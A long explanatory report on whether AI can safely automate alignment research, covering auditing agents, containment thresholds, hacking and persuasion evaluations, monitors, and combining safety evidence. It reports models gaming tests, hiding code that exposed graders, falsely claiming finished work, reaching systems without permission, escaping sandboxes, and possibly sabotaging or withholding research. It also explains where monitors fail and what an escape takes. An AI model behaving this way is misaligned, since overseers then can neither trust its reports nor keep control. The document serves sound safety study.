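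Tools that examine the network's internals helped the agent less than the best conversational tools did. One that labelled the network's features helped little. An activation oracle, which is an AI that describes a network's activity in ordinary language, was among the best of these internal tools and beat conversation alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues and still not help, because the agent used it too little, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn them into an explanation.

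An earlier agent from Anthropic had a similar difficulty. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the hidden goal of a specially trained model only 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers combined the findings of many agents, the success rate rose to 42%. Running many agents made up for part of the weakness, as people who support using many fast copies of an AI hope it will.

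In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an agent worked together to audit five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three and didn't accuse either of the others. But the saboteurs hadn't been taught to conceal what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that such an audit would catch a scheming model.

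In all three studies, people had planted the faults, so they could tell whether an investigation had succeeded. When an agent finds nothing in a new model, the developer auditing it can't tell whether the agent missed a fault.

### Two open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents problems without a score to improve. They found two groups of researchers with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent built on Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, but not its methods or results. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

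One question, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. That question is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing systems, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

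But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early ones. The agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it committed to arguing in its paper that no detector of the kind it wanted could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

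The agents responded to criticism by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, not by changing direction. They asked AI reviewers to read their drafts, and the reviewers noticed many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision. The agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The agents were honest about their results, however. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to game the assessment, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Some helper agents invented or misreported results on five occasions, but the main agent caught each one. The papers failed because of poor judgement, which would be a problem even in an AI with no wish to deceive anyone.

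People wrote the questions, set the budgets and judged the results. They also fixed a fault in the agents' software, gave the agents an extra day and asked for a more readable draft.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But they released the expert reviews and most of the agents' work, so others can check their interpretation. When they repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same problems appeared. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one.

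A later study, *Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026), also found that people matter most when there is no score yet. It found that people still play a pivotal role when agents create new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas made no difference, but their agents already had benchmarks, while the agents in the later study had to help make them. *Aligning Autoresearch* also includes a test, HackBench, which shows that current research agents aren't good enough at locating where an AI has gamed its score.

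### How capable does an AI have to be for each target?

A success sets an upper limit on *R*, but a failure is weaker evidence that *R* is higher, because the same AI might have succeeded with better software or more time. Here is how the results bear on the five targets.

| Target | What AI systems have managed | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up human researchers | Opus 4.8 can build and run experiments by itself | How much sooner a whole alignment project finishes |
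| Fix measurable faults in today's models | Opus 4.8 can reduce ten known faults in small models | Whether the repairs last through further training |
| Align a slightly stronger system | Sonnet 5 can find useful training examples for one | Whether it could also deal with faults that nobody had listed |
| Take over all safety research | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on narrower open questions | How much more capable an AI would have to be |
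| Solve alignment for a superintelligence outright | No direct evidence | What level of capability it would take |

Opus 4.8 did well on the ten faults and badly on the two open questions, so its overall capability can't explain the difference. Much of the difference probably comes from whether the task had a reliable score. With a score, an agent can see when an idea has failed and whether a change has helped, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were poor at working out either for themselves. For work that people can turn into a good benchmark, *R* may already be below the level of mid-2026 models. For the rest of the field, it depends on how soon AI judgement improves.

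Turning a problem into a benchmark is itself alignment research. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 4 November 2026) separates designing and running experiments from conceptual work, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work and says it is often the hardest part of present empirical research. He can easily imagine AI automating the experiments without automating benchmark design. Bowkis and colleagues expect that, at this early stage, people will still set the targets, judge how far results generalise and assemble the overall case that a system is safe.

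Wen and colleagues describe one way that success on measurable problems could help with the others. If agents found a method for learning from weak teachers that worked in every subject, people could use it to train AIs on research tasks that they can't judge well. That would let an AI at today's level help build one capable of the fourth target. The failure on Sonnet 4 shows that the agents haven't yet found such a method.

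Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. This should provide more evidence about open questions, but the results for Fable 5 may be hard to interpret because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

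## Have dangerous abilities arrived before the ability to do alignment research?

The models that can now reduce known faults in other AIs have also become much better at breaking into computers and changing people's minds. A contained AI can do alignment research only if its research ability passes the research threshold *R* before its dangerous skills pass the danger threshold *D*. Nobody has measured either threshold directly. Testers have measured separate skills, often in different models, so the order of their results is only partial evidence of which threshold comes first.

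### Hacking

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole cyberattack by themselves. In a simulation called The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps to gain full control of it. AISI estimates this would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, finishing in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

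By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts. It also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that this improvement came from a later version of the same model, so a developer who tests a model only once could miss a large change.

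The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the models weren't penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI also gave the models network access at the start. That is an important limitation for judging the risk from outside criminals, but it matters less for containment, because an AI research assistant already works on its developer's computers.

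AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that a model completes with a given reliability. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If a time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

In February 2026, AISI put *d* at 4.7 months for the best models since late 2024, which means almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. The tests were by then too easy to measure them well. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

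Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale of hacking ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the first model to reach it.

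In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control. These results bear more directly on containment than AISI's simulations do, because developers also use sandboxes and limited permissions to confine AI agents. OpenAI made the assessment itself. The finding led to extra restrictions on Astra's development and release, but it was also good publicity for the model's skill.

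AI labs' agents also reached outside systems without permission during tests in 2026. After one of these incidents, OpenAI built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra, the better hacker of the two, never did, though a scheming model that recognised the decoys would also have left them alone.

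### Persuasion and biology

Containment also depends on the people who run it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' views on British policy. The strangers rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

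The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

Developers could impose the same limits on a research assistant. At 51 words every 92 seconds, it could still send its supervisor about 16,000 words in an eight-hour day. But in a short conversation it would be as persuasive as a coached champion, and nobody tested conversations that last for months.

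The AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered the questions again five to ten months later. This is less reassuring for containment, because a guard who lets an AI out has to be convinced only once. But changing a stranger's stated opinion is probably much easier than getting a trained guard to break a rule.

One of the experiments did measure an action, which was donating to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. People who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 21 pence more than a comparison group, while professional canvassers raised the average by about 7 pence. Donating part of a small bonus is a much smaller act than helping an AI escape.

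Much of the evidence on biological weapons concerns models' knowledge. On AISI's question sets, people with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models have far surpassed these experts in biology and are catching up in chemistry. AISI adds that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as useful in a laboratory as a PhD researcher, although models have made considerable progress at writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed.

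Biological skill creates a different problem from hacking. An oracle that never left its machine could still do great harm if somebody followed its instructions for making a weapon, so this skill matters mostly for deciding which questions people may ask. To use a pathogen itself, an AI would first need people or equipment outside its computer.

### How much research AI does at the companies

On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, however, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and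 very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

OpenAI measured these figures itself, using an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which makes the success rates easier to interpret but probably also removes many of the fuzzy tasks that matter most in alignment research.

Anthropic uses a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to AI that works with no person involved. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic reported Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also said that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any area the company had measured.

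The 26% is also Anthropic's own figure, and it covers AI research in general. In a sample week in July, only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for this research went to safety. The company warns that this is an imperfect guide to effort, because safety research can take a lot of time without much computing. Still, an AI could lead a large share of a company's research and very little of its alignment research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that benchmarks may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

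METR, an outside non-profit that tests AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant.

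In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's figure, because by the formula given earlier, making half of the work 12 times as fast would make the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's estimate has weaknesses of its own. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic was also allowed to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended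 the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. He also summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. His reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Commentators disagree about how soon that will change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges such forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI reliably completes much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the time horizon for OpenAI's real internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than those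 forecasts predict.

### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

The benchmark charts that Naam criticises rely heavily on METR's time horizon, usually defined as the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that METR put Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Models capable of 20-hour and 200-hour tasks might have scored almost the same.

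Cheating caused a second problem in June. METR (2026) detected attempts to cheat more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and the model's result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. The evaluation was meant to measure software skill, but it partly measured hacking. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that exposed the tests it was supposed to pass.

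Hacking and software engineering skills have also improved at similar speeds. AISI calculates from METR's data that the time horizon for software tasks, at 80% reliability, doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024 until Mythos Preview. It estimates that the time horizon for hacking doubled every 4.7 months over roughly the same period. On these measures, hacking didn't improve faster than software engineering before 2026. But software engineering is only part of alignment research, the part that AI already does well.

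On 20 November METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results as evidence about how public models could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly on work that a program can check but were weaker at judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

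These two tasks are much more like the hard parts of alignment research, such as benchmark design, than programming is. Some of METR's judges may have been too strict, but the result is consistent with how Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on open research questions.

### The results in order

The dates below are mostly when the results became public. The models must have had the abilities somewhat earlier.

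| Date | Result | Ability | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview finishes a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Hacking | AISI |
| May 2026 | A newer version finishes it in 6 of 10, and a second simulation in 3 of 10 | Hacking | AISI |
| By May 2026 | Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours | Software, which also helps with hacking | METR |
| June 2026 | AI out-persuades debate champions | Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues |
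| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Research under supervision | Anthropic itself |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI places Astra at its Critical level | Hacking | OpenAI itself |
| 6 September 2026 | OpenAI announces an automated research intern | Research under supervision | OpenAI itself |
| 5 November 2026 | METR finds Anthropic's models improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Research, mostly with AI as an assistant | METR, using Anthropic's data |
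| 20 November 2026 | METR's staff find no AI-designed evaluation useful | Research judgement | METR |
| No exact date | Models far surpass PhD-level experts on biology questions | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | AISI |

By late 2026, AI was more persuasive than skilled people and had reached OpenAI's highest level for hacking, while its research judgement was still poor. Sceptics would expect this order. But the milestones aren't equally difficult, and there is no common scale for comparing a simulated attack with a share of a company's research.

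Following one model avoids some of this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but completed only half of the 32-step attack on average. Nine agents built on it also did better than two researchers on the problem of learning from a weaker teacher. Yet in a review of Anthropic's risk report in May, METR (2026) concluded from later evidence that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields. The evidence in the report would probably not have convinced METR.

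Opus 4.6 could therefore do useful alignment work before it could complete a simulated attack, even one with no defenders. For problems with a reliable score, this is evidence that *R* is below *D*, at least if containment fails through hacking. It doesn't show the same for the harder target of taking over all safety research. Models with much stronger hacking skills have since appeared, but none has shown the judgement that this target requires.

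### Is a Critical hacker already beyond containment?

To escape, an AI has to find a flaw in the particular system that confines it, exploit the flaw without anyone noticing in time, and then find computers on which it can keep running. Hacking skill alone is not enough for this. Suppose an escape takes five such steps and the AI has an 80% chance of completing each one undetected. Its chance of completing all five is then about 33%. That risk would be far too high for a developer to accept, but the example shows how an AI could be excellent at every step and still usually fail.

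Real containment also includes the active defence that AISI's simulations lacked. According to Raj, an automated monitor checks every action by the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's busiest internal platform before it takes effect. In August the monitor blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. This is Anthropic's own account, and the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through.

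Defenders can use AI as well. OpenAI is telling the software's maintainers about two of the flaws Astra discovered. Developers could also have a model search their sandboxes for weaknesses before they put a stronger model inside. Each repair would raise *D*, provided the model reported everything it found.

OpenAI continued to develop Astra after classifying it as a Critical model, which suggests the company believes it can still manage the danger. But it doesn't rely on containment alone. It describes monitoring as a second layer of defence behind alignment, and writes that such safeguards can't replace good alignment as models become more capable. Astra's release is therefore poor evidence that *D* lies above Astra's level, since the model might be safe mainly because it doesn't try to escape.

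Hacking ability may also have come early because hacking is a crisp task, which suits current training methods, while choosing a research direction is a fuzzy one. If so, developers have some control over the order, since they can train a model less on hacking, as Anthropic tried to do with Opus 4.7. They have no equally simple way to train judgement. Until they find one, more of the current training will probably improve programming and hacking faster than the parts of alignment research that AI still does badly.

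## Could people rely on alignment work from an AI weak enough to contain?

An AI can be too weak to escape and still do alignment work that leads to disaster. Containment limits what the AI can do itself, but it doesn't stop people from following its mistaken advice when they build a successor.

Bowkis and colleagues analyse this danger using a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Each round of research ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Developers use that agent if the estimate is high enough. The estimates must also be calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the agents given a 99% chance of not scheming are not scheming.

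The plan can fail in three ways.

| Failure | What people see | What they probably do next | Does containment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds a solution | Methods that don't work | Hold back or try something else | There is little for it to prevent |
| The AI makes mistakes that nobody notices | Work that looks right | Build an unsafe successor | No |
| The AI sabotages the research | Work that looks right | Build an unsafe successor | It can stop an escape, but not bad advice |

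Finding no solution is the safest of these outcomes, because developers know they have failed and can hold back, though a competitor may go ahead. Sabotage requires a scheming AI. Bowkis and colleagues set both outcomes aside and argue that unnoticed mistakes could cause a catastrophe even if no agent schemed.

Carlsmith points out that a scheming AI might withhold its best ideas. Its work would then look the same as that of an AI without those ideas, so the two failures can be hard to tell apart.

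Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, suggests that an AI's honest mistakes may be a more serious safety problem than its lack of effort. An AI that cares mainly about appearing to succeed behaves that way on easy tasks too, so people notice. If developers fix that, the AI will seem aligned, but its answers to hard problems may still be wrong in ways that neither people nor the AI can see.

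### Judging safety from indirect evidence

Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to take over, so researchers have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and signals from inside the network. There is no clear standard for judging this evidence, and people may consistently get it wrong.

Science has a long record of such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, that light travels through a substance called the aether. They gave this up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because new experiments kept exposing old mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this process, because people may discover that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after they have released a misaligned AI.

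That argument is strongest for the final decision about a dangerous system. Researchers can often find mistakes about weaker systems without much harm, and learn from them. But a method can work on every weaker system and fail on the first one that can deceive its testers.

As one of Leike's readers pointed out, routine work also involves judgement calls. The people who write the overall assessment depend on these calls, often without knowing about them.

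### When several tests share a flaw

Even if every piece of research is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose researchers run five tests for scheming, and each misses a scheming model 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 0.03%. But if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they may all fail on the same models, and the probability that they miss together can be as high as 20%.

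The difference has a large effect on the final estimate. Let *s* be the probability of scheming before the tests and *m* the probability that all the tests miss it. If honest models always pass, the probability that a model which passes everything is scheming is

*sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*).

With *s* at 10%, the tests reduce the risk to about one in 28,000 if they are independent, but only to about one in 46 if they always miss together. Researchers who assumed independence in the second case would underestimate the risk by a factor of roughly 600.

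They usually won't know which case they are in. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the tests always miss together and a 90% chance that the tests are independent. The combined miss rate is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.032%, or about 2.03%. A sixth test of the same kind reduces it only to 2.01%. A sixth test that also misses 20% of the time but is certain not to share the others' flaw reduces it to about 0.4%. Automated researchers can easily supply more tests, but a different kind of test helps much more.

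Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all report evidence against scheming. Taken separately, they make the risk look low, but they might all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. If a new agent learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable.

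Checking papers in pairs can miss these connections. For example, three tests might each miss a fault half the time, with any two independent of each other, but with the third missing exactly when the first two give the same result. All three would then miss the fault together a quarter of the time, instead of the eighth expected if all three were independent.

Engineers who write safety cases can partly address this problem by drawing a network of the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and calculating how doubt about one affects the rest. The network includes only the connections that somebody has thought of. Developers could also ask an agent to choose a few key papers so that people have less evidence to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice.

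### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

People make all these errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find them harder to catch in an AI's work.

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers notice 90. If training eliminates 85 of those 90 and none of the other 10, the agent now makes only 15 errors, but reviewers miss two-thirds of them, up from a tenth. The work has improved, but by less than reviewers would think, because the number of errors they see has fallen from 90 to 5.

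An AI may also make mistakes that no person would. It might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who thought to check the filename could easily fix this. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might recognise a test from its style, which few reviewers would check.

Agents with the same weights and training data tend to share blind spots, as Trammell found with copies of one model. A copy that reviews another copy's work may therefore miss the same errors. Agents that learn from the same automated judge also pick up that judge's biases.

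The research becomes harder to check as the number of papers grows. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a flaw, while 1,000 form almost 500,000. Reviewers may also be under pressure to read quickly, which makes them more likely to miss an error in any single paper.

Finally, an AI might justify its solution with concepts people don't have, or with patterns learned from far more data than anyone could read, and reviewers who can't follow the argument can't find its errors. This problem matters least for an AI weak enough to contain, because its reasoning is more likely to resemble a human expert's. The other four reasons apply to weaker systems as well.

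The problem could grow once agents choose their own measures of success. In most automated research so far, people have chosen the measures. If an agent invents a flawed measure that is then optimized in thousands of later experiments, the flaw affects all of them.

These are arguments about what is likely, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewed AI research contains more errors than reviewed human research. They suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. Developers can also study an AI in ways they can't study a human colleague, such as repeating its work from the same starting point and reading the reasoning it wrote down as it worked.

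### How often models cheat or claim too much

Current models already misreport their own work, particularly when a task is impossible. Bowkis and colleagues cite the figures below for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Tries to cheat on impossible coding tasks | 45%, or 37.5% when told not to |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The same | 37.5%, or 20% when told not to |
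| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | 45%, or 12.5% when told not to |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Falsely claims to have finished an impossible programming task | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | The same | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same | 29% |

The Claude figures come from the system card for Opus 4.7, the report Anthropic published with the model, and *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces them. They are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 attempts per model. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts. The larger drop for Opus 4.7 suggests that a simple instruction can prevent much, but not all, of the cheating.

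The GPT figures come from tests by Apollo Research, which checks AI systems for scheming, and OpenAI reports them in its own system card. GPT-5.5 did much worse than its predecessors on the impossible task but showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially greater risk of catastrophic scheming than the earlier ones. The 29% figure is therefore better evidence of bluffing than of sabotage.

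The testers chose tasks that couldn't be completed honestly, so neither figure is an error rate for ordinary work. But alignment researchers don't know in advance which of their problems have solutions. An agent told to find a method that makes a successor safe might have an impossible task, and nobody could contradict it if it claimed success.

Rates in everyday use are much lower. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks at OpenAI. At that rate, a programme of 100,000 tasks would contain about 250 such cases. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

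Monitoring can catch many of these cases, but it works best on kinds of misbehaviour that people have already described. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an AI monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It recognised 97.6% of a small set of real cases that people had rated as level 3. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle an unforeseen problem. The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could have missed most of the unfamiliar ones. OpenAI was working on ways to send them unusual cases with lower ratings.

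Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in many of the automated alignment experiments, reports that it was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. But it also tended to reason about how its answers would be graded, as one would expect if training teaches a model to please its reviewers. Anthropic gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. It ignored a correction in three and skipped an easy check in two.

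Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The model was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made up facts slightly more often. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's work inside the company found no sign that it was hiding its abilities or evading oversight. This kind of overconfidence can make a safety assessment wrong even if the model isn't scheming.

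### Starting with research that experiments can test

Carlsmith agrees that some alignment research is hard to evaluate, and proposes first automating the part that researchers can test by experiment. Many of these experiments run on computers, so slower physical processes don't delay them. He would then use a great deal of this automated empirical work to improve the methods for checking conceptual work.

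He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating how somebody produced it. A detective might believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who can catch innocent mistakes in a program, but not deliberately hidden ones, can still rely on the review if there is good evidence that the programmer wasn't hiding anything.

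Automated researchers could test both kinds of evaluation, and Carlsmith suggests several experiments:

- Keep recent results in string theory, a branch of theoretical physics, out of a model's training data. Then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and see whether AI help allows people to find errors they had missed.
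- Train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, to estimate how it will do at difficulty 3, where people can't check the answers.

The last experiment fails if the model behaves well at difficulty 2 to mislead people about difficulty 3. Carlsmith's optimism about this kind of evidence therefore depends on preventing or detecting scheming. He also doubts that AI help can make up for every lack of expertise. A large team of untrained people would probably struggle to judge new work in string theory, even after listening to AIs debate it. But he is discussing research at the level of top human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's.

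Companies have a commercial reason to solve part of this problem, because they also want AI that can do reliable work in biology and business. But Carlsmith notes that the solutions may arrive too late, and that mistakes in those fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment. If an AI's bad advice ruins an ordinary training run, the developer can try again. Most importantly, he thinks alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences, because experiments can't test its conceptual part.

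He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that the case for its safety would still be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk. That task worries Bowkis and colleagues most. Their plan requires an overall assessment before people use each new agent, so people can't postpone the task until automated research has made it easier.

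### Teaching AIs better judgement

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents on tasks that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on something easier to check and rely on generalisation, the tendency of a skill learned on one task to carry over to another. For example, to get an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Both tasks seem to require an understanding of what makes models honest.

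But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting misleading results. To find out whether its skill at predicting results had carried over to designing experiments, developers would have to judge the experiments it designed, which they couldn't do in the first place. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts when skills generalise or a better way to evaluate experiment designs.

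The other approach, scalable oversight, is meant to provide that better evaluation. People can have two AIs debate a difficult judgement and examine the point that decides the disagreement, or they can break the judgement into smaller ones. Breaking it up helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For example, to assess a claim that an experiment shows a new model is honest, a reviewer could separately check the code, the statistics and whether the result is likely to hold for the new model. The code and statistics become much easier to check, but whether the result will hold is still a matter of judgement.

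People also have to combine the pieces into an overall judgment. In the usual form of debate, the AIs break a claim into a logical argument, which holds if every step is correct. The parts of a safety assessment are probability estimates that may share a flaw, as in the example of the five tests. Existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to combine them.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest reducing the amount of evidence instead. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies that captured the lessons of a much larger collection, and another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new studies, and developers could train agents to write better ones. However, this test only measures how faithfully the new studies reflect the old ones, so if the whole collection rested on a false assumption, even a perfect summary would repeat it.

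### A higher threshold or a smaller job

An AI that sometimes finds the right answer is of little use if nobody can tell when it has. For alignment work that people can't check, the research threshold *R* is therefore the level at which the AI's judgement is reliable enough to act on. Suppose an AI at 115 on an invented scale sometimes discovers a working alignment method, but an AI must reach 135 to be right often enough to rely on. If the danger threshold *D* is 125, people can contain the AI at 115 but not the one at 135.

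Developers could avoid this by giving the AI only work that people can follow and check. This would keep *R* low but limit the benefit. If half of alignment research is of this kind, by the speed-up formula even an AI that did that half instantly would only double the pace of research. People would still have to make the overall safety assessment, and they could make mistakes in it.

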